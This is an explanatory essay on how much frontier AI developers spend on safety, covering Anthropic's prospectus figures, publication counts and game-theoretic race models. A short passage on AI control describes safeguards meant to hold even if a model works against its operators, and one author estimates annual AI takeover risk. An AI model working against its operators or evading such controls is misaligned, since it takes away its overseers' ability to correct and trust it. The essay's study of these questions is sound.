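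Finke's study leaves out Chinese developers, along with Meta, Mistral and xAI, partly because they lack a convenient list of publications and partly because he considered them less important. He describes a common belief that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba give safety fewer resources than American companies do, but he did not test it.

Finke acknowledges weaknesses in his method. It counts every item equally, although a blog post on a company's front page differs in kind from a paper in an index, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so the data do not support a firm ranking. OpenAI's sample is especially small, averaging about six posts a year, so a single post can change one year's share by 17 percentage points before smoothing.

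One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke agreed and said he would probably need to make a second version. Another commenter noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers the share of its research that counts as safety.

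That reader's more basic objection was that frontier developers rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. This can distort the result a lot. For example, a hypothetical company with 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects might publish half of its safety work and a twentieth of its capability work. Outsiders would see 10 safety papers and 4 capability papers, so safety would appear to be 71% of its research when it is really 20%. If the company then published 16 capability papers instead of 4, perhaps to advertise a new product, the published share would fall to 38% even though its research hadn't changed.

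Finke suggests something similar for Anthropic, whose staff may have had more to say about products such as its programming tool, Claude Code. The missing blog is another reason to doubt the apparent decline. His data are useful for seeing what companies choose to publicise, but are poor evidence of how much those companies spend on safety.

### Money

Company accounts should be the most reliable source, because auditors check them and misleading investors is illegal. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $81 billion, a record for a stock market debut, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

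Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Of that, $2.38 billion went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Free access to Claude accounted for the rest.

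None of these amounts shows safety spending separately. Anthropic's main cost headings are cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety researchers' pay and the chips they use would normally count as research and development, while a classifier that screens customers' requests would add to the cost of revenue. If classifiers with an overhead of 1% had screened every paid request in the first half of 2026, they would have cost about $24 million, and investors could not have found that sum in the accounts.

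According to The Indian Express, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

Accounts are even less useful for measuring income that a company gives up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That may well be true, but an auditor could not confirm it, because accounts do not record sales that were never made.

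A company also has reasons to describe its safety costs differently to different people. It wants investors to expect profits, and the public, regulators and job applicants to think it responsible. thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down in the prospectus its willingness to pay real costs for safety. If so, the prospectus and the essay may be biased in opposite directions.

Anthropic also says that customers want more computing power than it has, so safety work may cost it more than the price of the chips. If the July week was typical, half a year's safety computing cost roughly $360 million, or six per cent of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers, so the same computing power might have brought in $2.4 billion. That is probably too high, because extra customers might pay less and some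 of the chips would otherwise have gone to training, but the real cost could easily be several times the amount in Anthropic's accounts.

Less information is available about OpenAI. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through press reports, not an official filing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. These totals don't show safety spending separately either, since a payment to Microsoft could cover a customer's request, a training run or a safety test.

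### Compared with a third of research budgets

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other researchers have proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety. None of the published figures measures exactly that share.

| Date | Measure | Figure | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Compute OpenAI promised for superalignment | 20% of what it had secured, over four years | OpenAI, in Kahn | Anonymous sources say the team never came close to getting it |
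| 2025 | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs | $7.33 billion, with no separate safety figure | Draft prospectus, in Reuters | US rules require an audit of annual accounts |
| 2025 | OpenAI's total costs | $34 billion, with no separate safety figure | Press reports, in Cape Fear Advisors | Audited, but not in a public filing |
| January 2026 | Safety's share of publications | Up at OpenAI, slightly up at Google DeepMind, down at Anthropic | Finke | Outside estimate with public code |
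| March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four developers | 373 of more than 11,000 (3.4%) | Glass.ai, in Mint | Outside estimate that three of the companies dispute |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs | $8.95 billion, with no separate safety figure | Prospectus, in Tom's Hardware | Companies do not usually have half-year accounts audited |
| July 2026 | Safety's share of Anthropic's research and development compute | 6% in one week | Anthropic, in The Indian Express | None reported |
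| September 2026 | OpenAI compute moved from training towards safety | 5% to 10% | Chen, in Newsroom America | None reported |
| November 2026 | Anthropic staff moving to safety projects | More than 100, after dozens earlier | Amodei, in Mathur | None reported |

Anthropic's 6% is the closest comparison, since computing power is the largest part of its costs and the 6% is a share of research and development spending. It is less than a fifth of the proposed third. On the rough figures for the first half of 2026, a third of the $5.93 billion would be about $2 billion, compared with $360 million at 6%.

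OpenAI might be nearer to giving safety a third of its research compute, but only on favourable assumptions. If two-thirds of its computing power goes to research and development, as at Anthropic, a third of that is 22% of its total. Even if the shift gave safety the full 10% of total compute, OpenAI would have needed to be giving it 12% beforehand to reach a third. Kahn's reporting on the superalignment team makes that seem unlikely, although two years had passed and the company has other safety teams.

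The staff figures also fall far short of a third. The 373 people would make up a third of the research staff only if the four companies had about 1,100 researchers in total. They probably have many more, even if most of their 11,000 employees do other jobs.

A broad definition of safety would narrow these gaps, because a developer could count instruction training, ordinary security and all pre-release testing, much of which it would pay for anyway. A company under pressure to reach a third could get much of the way there by relabelling existing projects, so such a target would need a common definition and someone to enforce it.

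Spending on safety can also rise while its share of the total falls. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, if safety's share of compute spending halved over a year, the amount spent on it would still double. The amount matters most for a research problem that needs a certain number of experiments, whichever company runs them. The share is more informative if each advance in capabilities creates new safety work, because it then roughly indicates whether safety work is keeping up with capabilities.

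Neither number measures how safe the models are. Anthropic's weapons classifiers became stronger and cheaper to run, so a developer can get more protection while spending less. A target for research spending partly avoids this problem, because Anthropic found the saving through research. It could still reward a company for expensive projects that produce nothing useful.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of these figures. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access similar to an employee's. They could compare the company's 6% figure with its records of chip use over a whole year, if Anthropic let them see the records and publish the result.

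## How a developer decides how much to pay

Published figures show roughly how much developers spend on safety, but not why they choose that amount. In a simple account called the safety-usefulness trade-off model, a developer will give up only so much of an AI system's usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out the model and explains when it fails.

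The post offers several definitions of usefulness. One is the developer's speed as a percentage of what it would be if the developer ignored the danger from its own models. Under this definition, a safety measure that slows all the developer's work by a fifth reduces usefulness by 20%, whether it uses up chips or staff time.

### Four measures under a fixed budget

Suppose a developer that takes no precautions has a 20% chance of a serious accident and can choose among four measures. The figures are invented, and the reductions in risk add up.

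| Measure | Slowdown | Reduction in risk | Reduction per 1% of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening requests for help with weapons | 1% | 2 points | 2 |
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | 4% | 6 points | 1.5 |
| Isolating risky experiments | 5% | 4 points | 0.8 |
| Testing by outsiders before release | 10% | 5 points | 0.5 |

A developer that accepts a 5% slowdown can use screening and monitoring, which reduce the risk from 20% to 12%. If it accepts a 10% slowdown, it can add isolation, and the risk falls to 8%. At 20%, it can use all four measures, and the risk falls to 3%. The first 5% of slowdown removes eight points of risk, while the last 10% removes only five.

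Buying the best value first can give a worse result, because a developer can't buy part of a measure. A developer with a budget of 9% who buys screening and monitoring has 4% left, which is too little for isolation. If it skips screening, the best value of the four, it can buy both monitoring and isolation, which removes ten points instead of eight.

Suppose engineers halve the cost of monitoring, from 4% to 2%. A developer with a budget of 5% can now use the same two measures for 3%. The remaining 2% isn't enough to add a third, so the developer works faster at the same risk. A developer with a budget of 8% can use the saving to add isolation, which lowers the risk from 12% to 8%. Halving the cost of outside testing would make no difference to a developer with a budget of 5%. A developer with a budget of 10% would replace isolation with testing, which would lower the risk from 8% to 7%.

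*Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance* opens with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as ever. Cheaper safety measures reduce risk only if developers spend at least some of the savings on more safety.

### Why real developers may choose differently

The model fits what Redwood Research calls a "rushed reasonable developer". This company agrees exactly with its adviser about the risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and it would be disastrous if that rival took the lead. It will look for the most safety it can get from whatever resources it spends. Anything that makes it more capable should increase its safety budget, as long as extra speed matters less to it the more speed it has. Redwood Research adds that this effect is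 weaker in practice, because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

Pressing such a developer to spend more on safety would be a mistake, because it has already weighed the danger from its own models against the danger from its rival. Spending more would increase the danger from the rival by more than it reduced the danger from the developer's own models. Cheaper safety measures would still help it. Pushing for higher safety budgets therefore makes sense only if real developers underestimate the risk or care too little about it.

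The model can also fit a developer that cares less about risk, as long as people who understand the risk can bargain with it. Valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company makes changes. If the company will concede anything up to a certain cost, employees can ask for the measures that reduce risk most. They can also see whether the company keeps its word, because they work there.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the developer's, because the developer then buys whatever satisfies them most cheaply. In the example above, suppose the public gives developers credit only for outside testing. A developer with a budget of 10% spends all of it on testing, and the risk is 15% instead of 8%.

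Redwood Research gives several examples of such pressure. Employees may be angry about something that matters little. Outside assessors must focus on problems they can explain to their audience. Legislators must choose measures in advance and prefer ones inspectors can check, and companies lobby to change the wording.

A law that capped the total risk would avoid this, since each developer would meet the cap in the cheapest way it could. The post argues that such a law is implausible. Its author expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year, and thinks a government that believed this would take far more drastic action than negotiating the exact limit. He therefore expects official risk assessments to be too low. His percentages are guesses, but the argument requires only that the true risk be well above anything a regulator would knowingly allow.

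Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, alongside its own safety policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company will use one document to comply with the law and another "for real". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that the framework puts no binding limits on how Anthropic uses its models internally. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends the lack of limits as necessary for flexibility.

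This means that people trying to reduce risk have to consider not only what a demand costs the developer, but also whether it is easy to explain, easy to verify and popular with an influential group. It also helps if a measure works even when a company adopts it half-heartedly. Redwood Research favours AI control partly for this reason. Control means safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its operators, and outsiders can test them more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned.

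### Harm that falls on others

Externalities hold down safety spending even when a developer understands the risk perfectly. If it considers only its own costs, it adds safety until

marginal cost = reduction in risk × total harm × share of the harm the developer bears

The marginal cost is the cost of the next small addition to safety, and the reduction in risk is how much that addition lowers the risk. The share is 1 for society as a whole, so society would want the developer to keep adding safety for longer.

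Suppose an accident would do $3 billion of harm, and its probability starts at 10% and halves with each additional $10 million of safety spending. The last three columns show the expected harm that each additional $10 million prevents.

| Total safety spending | Chance of accident | Saving for society | Saving for a developer that bears a third | Saving for a developer that bears a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
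| $10 million | 5% | $150 million | $50 million | $7.5 million |
| $20 million | 2.5% | $75 million | $25 million | $3.8 million |
| $30 million | 1.25% | $37.5 million | $12.5 million | $1.9 million |
| $40 million | 0.63% | $18.8 million | $6.3 million | $0.9 million |
| $50 million | 0.31% | $9.4 million | $3.1 million | $0.5 million |

Each step is worth taking if it saves more than $10 million. Society would want the developer to spend $40 million. A developer that bears a third of the harm stops at $30 million, which leaves twice the risk that $40 million would. One that bears a twentieth spends nothing, so the chance of an accident stays at 10%.

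Underestimating the risk has the same effect on spending as bearing a smaller share of the harm. A developer that bears a third of the harm but thinks the danger is half as great as it really is will act as though it bore a sixth. It will stop spending at $20 million, leaving a risk of 2.5%.

The share of the harm that a developer pays for probably shrinks as accidents get worse, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A company worth $2 trillion that did $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most a fifth of it. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

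Financial markets are also bad at pricing the worst case. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Its executives would die too, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid that outcome. But their lives are a tiny part of the total loss, so a selfish executive might accept a risk that would be indefensible once everyone else's lives were counted.

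### What raises and lowers willingness to pay

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. Under a rule like this, a developer has good reason to meet the standard of reasonable care but less reason to exceed it. Amodei doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety without regulation, and thezvi agrees that liability alone can't align a company's incentives with society's.

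An unsafe model can also cost its developer money without a lawsuit. Anthropic tells investors that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

Reputation is a less reliable incentive because developers partly share it. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. A careful company can therefore suffer for another's accident, while the company responsible bears only part of the damage.

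Employees' beliefs can matter as much as money. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10% (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). A company that employs many people who share his view will find it harder to cut safety work. Anthropic presents its mission as an advantage in hiring but warns that competitive pressure could pull it away from that mission (newmoney, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*).

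Better evidence of danger should make developers willing to do more for safety, though perhaps not much more. Redwood Research expects the evidence to be confusing enough that developers can partly discredit it. A developer's beliefs also affect which safety measures it will accept. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely if they are careful enough, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. That belief supports spending on safeguards but not an indefinite pause. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

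Investors can push a developer to spend more or less on safety. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that "model misbehavior" matters to investors because it could stop AI companies from growing. That gives them a reason to support work that prevents embarrassing failures. But they also expect revenue, which safety work can delay.

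Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi reports, so other shareholders can't simply vote for less caution. But the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and it needs its revenue to keep growing to pay for this, whoever controls the votes.

That revenue depends on new models, so delaying a release for safety is expensive. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic tells investors that frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier", and that it released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei called for slower progress.

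OpenAI seems to have felt the same pressure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* cites ten current and former employees who described OpenAI shifting resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. In December 2025, after a new Google model beat OpenAI's on independent tests, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve the chatbot. One former employee said OpenAI had "less of a luxury to slow down" because competitors could push ahead.

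Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. Most of the examples also concern research in general, such as work on video models, rather than safety. The clearest exception is Andrea Vallone, who led research on how OpenAI's models should behave and left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

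In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its most expensive promise, a 2023 pledge to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others carried on.

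A reasonable developer in a hurry would give the same explanation as a company that just didn't want to lose customers. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart by what they say, which is one reason to look for choices that require a company to give something up.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make developers willing to pay more for safety. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to make its rivals adopt them. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

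Rivals can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract good staff, and Amodei's most specific evidence is about hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He sometimes sees similar effects on customers and the media.

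Amodei admits that this strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field. He thinks the strategy still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Anthropic once made the much stronger claim that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin criticised the remark, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, as thezvi reports.

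thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races at once. By racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, it draws others into both races. He considers the standard of safety at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he does not think the additional speed is worth it. And if a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei accepts, the case for being first is weaker.

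The disagreement is over whether a leading company's good example lowers risk by more than its competition raises it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rival systems would carry a 7% chance of disaster if the company had never existed. Competition from the company rushes its rivals and raises the chance to 10%, and its good example then lowers it to 8%. The good example has helped, but the company has still made the world slightly less safe. If the rush had added only one percentage point, the company would have made the world safer.

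Both effects are hard to measure. In *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a discussion of an earlier Anthropic model, one participant thought the release was unlikely to speed up OpenAI, but that OpenAI might have invested less in alignment than it would have with a larger lead. The participant also believed that Anthropic's place at the frontier had improved OpenAI's safety research and commitments. These are one person's impressions, though they cover both effects.

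Some evidence suggests that rivals follow when one developer makes a commitment. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. But thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because protecting trade secrets makes that access expensive and annoying to provide. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

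The recruitment explanation also has the weakness that Redwood Research finds in outside pressure. Job candidates can reward a developer only for safety measures they can see from outside, so a rival has more reason to copy a published policy than an expensive internal safeguard.

Anthropic can point to expensive choices. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei lists strict filters on biological questions, a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and a delay of about four months before the general release of its Mythos models. thezvi accepts that such choices cost the company a lot, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. Calvin's own list includes the withdrawn pause pledge, about $500 billion in deals for computing power, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research.

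### Safety work that pays for itself

This pressure would be unnecessary if safety work earned back its cost. Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic also predicts in its prospectus that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI. Customers' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is evidence for this view.

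*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* takes the opposite position, arguing that for almost any goal, and almost any AI system that pursues it safely, some unsafe system would achieve more. This is plausible, because a system that can use any method has more options than one that must avoid dangerous methods. But the claim is about the best possible systems. A real developer's model is usually far from the best possible, so a single improvement can make it both safer and more useful.

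Whether more safety work pays for itself depends on how much the developer has already done. Suppose each month of testing costs $10 million. The first month finds faults that would have lost the company $30 million in sales, and the second finds faults that would have lost it $8 million. A company with no interest in safety would still pay for the first month. The second month has a net cost of $2 million, and only that amount counts toward the alignment tax.

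How much a developer will pay also depends on the kind of danger. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions or deletes their files, and they will pay to avoid it. They gain very little from a safeguard against biological weapons, because most of the people it protects are not customers. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against such weapons wrongly block so many legitimate requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. He calls this "very painful" but says Anthropic will keep the filters.

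## Why a race lowers safety: models of a single contest

Most of the examples so far hold rivals' behaviour fixed. In practice, a rival may respond to a careful developer by becoming less careful. Game theorists study such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set up a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds its AI first:

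score = c − s

Each unit of safety subtracts one unit of a developer's capability, so the alignment tax takes the form of lost speed. The winner avoids disaster with probability s, its level of safety. It gets a payoff of 1 if it avoids disaster, and everyone gets 0 if it doesn't.

A team gets a payoff of 1 − e when a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, a measure of how bad that outcome is for the team compared with disaster. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose nearly all its value if a rival finished first has a high e, even if it doesn't hate the rival.

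When every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two matter. Let Δ be the leader's lead over the second team. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s on average. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its average payoff is then almost s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

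With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team gets 0.2 by waiting and could get no more by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the second team would get 0.3 by waiting and nearly 0.4 by overtaking. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

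Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, e, but the e in this derivation is the second team's. A leader that becomes more worried about disaster still can't raise its safety above Δ/e unless it is prepared to lose. How much safety the leader is willing to choose therefore depends on how much its rival minds losing, and safety advocates inside the leading company can do little about that.

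The formula also gives a fairly favorable result for the leader, because it describes where the race stops if both teams start at full safety and cut a little at a time. If the second team dropped all its precautions at once, the leader could keep a safety level of only 0.2 in either example.

The number of teams and what they know about each other also affect the risk. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas for capabilities between 0 and 1.

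| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. If teams know nothing, each extra rival lowers a team's chance of winning, so it gains less from precautions. If they know everything, extra rivals tend to narrow the gap between the top two teams, so the leader has less room for safety.

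Knowledge about the teams' capabilities also raises the risk. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities all choose the same level of safety, so none cuts safety out of desperation. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same pattern among human players. A strong team will cut safety if it knows a rival is close behind.

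A higher µ lowers the risk, because winning then depends more on capability than on cutting corners. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge, doubling µ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. When µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it. At µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

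### Cheaper computing power

Armstrong and colleagues take each team's capability as given. Real developers have to buy much of theirs, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when the price changes. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

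safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly extra computing power helps. Safety means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 4 is four to one, or an 80% chance of avoiding it. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' combined performance. The winner gets a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one.

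The elasticity θ describes the trade-off between safety and performance. At θ = 1, a developer that raises performance by 1% lowers its odds of safety by about 1%, unless it also spends more on safety. At θ = 2, the odds fall by about 2%. At θ = 0, better performance doesn't affect safety, and below zero it makes the system safer.

This number determines whether cheaper computing power lowers safety. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the price falls so far that developers use four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. Performance doubles, and the additional safety work would by itself double the odds of safety. If θ is 0.5, the higher performance divides those doubled odds by 1.4, leaving them 1.4 times as high as before the price fell. If θ is 2, it divides them by four, leaving them half as high as before. In that case, a developer with odds of nine to one, a 90%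 chance of safety, would drop to 82%. In general, cheaper computing power makes identical developers less safe if θ is greater than α/β.

Subsidizing one developer also changes the gap between rivals. Jensen and colleagues modeled two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and then halved the price of computing power for one or both. When the trade-off between safety and performance was steep, helping the weaker developer was worse for safety than helping the stronger one. Both developers were already reluctant to spend on safety, and a closer race gave them more reason to put computing power into performance.

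The same thing happens in the earlier model. If a subsidy adds 0.1 to the second team's capability, a lead of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and the leader's safety halves. Subsidising the stronger developer instead widens its lead and lets it spend more on safety. But at the steepest trade-offs Jensen and colleagues tested, the safest policy was to subsidise nobody.

When the trade-off is mild, both developers are willing to pay for safety, and the main danger is that the weaker one falls so far behind that it neglects safety. Helping the weaker developer is then better if either developer could cause a disaster. If only the winner could cause one, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

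In the model, a very large subsidy for one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A real company could use the subsidy to build a more capable product and earn more from it, even with no rivals left.

Subsidising the more careful developer can reduce overall safety. It reliably helps only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only slightly, the less careful rival may cut its own safety by more than the subsidised developer adds. If one developer is more careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising the less careful one is often safer, because the less careful developer feels less pressure to cut safety when it is ahead,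 and the more careful one gives up less safety when behind than its rival would.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model on a computer at selected values, but did not prove them. They also had little evidence that safety improves with computing power in the way their formula assumes. The model is good evidence that a subsidy can have the opposite of its intended effect, but it can't show whether a particular subsidy would.

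### The Suicide Region

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, looks at the decision to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. The two players represent the United States and China. Waiting gives each more time for safety research, but the other may deploy first. The payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

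Here V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, D is the loss each player suffers in a disaster, and I is the cost of building the system. S is the follower's share of the value. Tan assumes S is close to zero, on the view that the first AGI would dominate everything else.

A player expects to lose (1 − π)D to a disaster whether it leads or follows, so this loss does not affect which it prefers. If S is zero, leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster. But a player expects to gain from deploying only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. The "suicide region" lies between these two thresholds, where a player would rather deploy than come second even though it expects to lose by deploying.

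For example, let I be 10, π be 80% and D be 100, in any unit of money. Leading is better than following once V passes 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only if V is above 37.5. At V = 25, the leader loses 10 on average and the follower loses 20. If D rises to 1,000, the leader loses 190 and the follower loses 200, so leading is still better by 10.

The comparison omits the possibility that both players wait and lose nothing, an outcome each player in the example would prefer to leading. A player gains by deploying only if it expects the other to deploy first, so there are two equilibria: both try to go first, or both hold back. Fear of coming second can sustain the race, but it doesn't make racing the only rational choice, as Tan claims. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly rejects the view that racing is each side's best option whatever the other does, partly because one side's racing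 makes the other more likely to race.

The size of the disaster matters again if a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The benefit of going first then rises by

D × (own π − rival's π)

which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a player puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the premium is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000. So the players who fear catastrophe most may be in the greatest hurry. Tan gives Amodei as an example, although Amodei denies that his "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI first.

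Tan also says that evidence suggests the United States and China are "rationally choosing to minimize the alignment tax". The evidence is thin, consisting of OpenAI's decision to disband its superalignment team, resignations by safety researchers, some press articles and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Tan says major laboratories have shut down safety teams but names only one. Aschenbrenner's essay, as Tan describes it, argues that the United States can't afford the tax, which is a reason to spend less on safety, not evidence that anyone does. None of the examples concerns a Chinese developer's safety work, and none measures safety spending.

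Other evidence suggests a weaker claim, that developers do less for safety than they have promised but more than the minimum. OpenAI reportedly broke its promise of computing power to the superalignment team, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. But a developer that minimised the alignment tax would do only the safety work that paid for itself, and Anthropic's biological filters and OpenAI's monitoring seem to go beyond that.

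### More than one winner

These three models depend on a large advantage from finishing first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives reasons why nobody may get such an advantage. Several developers could build advanced AI at about the same time, or espionage, independent discovery and the spread of the technology could prevent a monopoly.

Sharing the prize makes the race less intense. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, adapt the Armstrong model so that the winner gives part of its profits to causes that the losers also value. This works like reducing enmity (e). With a lead of 0.2, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. In the Suicide Region example, giving the follower a quarter of the value raises the threshold at which leading becomes attractive from 12.5 to 25. If the follower gets half, neither player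 has a competitive reason to go first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also lets the winner's advantage vary, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to give to capability research. Arriving earlier makes a company more likely to win a commercial prize, but does not guarantee it.

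| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving first matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Arriving first doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow one rule that maximises their joint profit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

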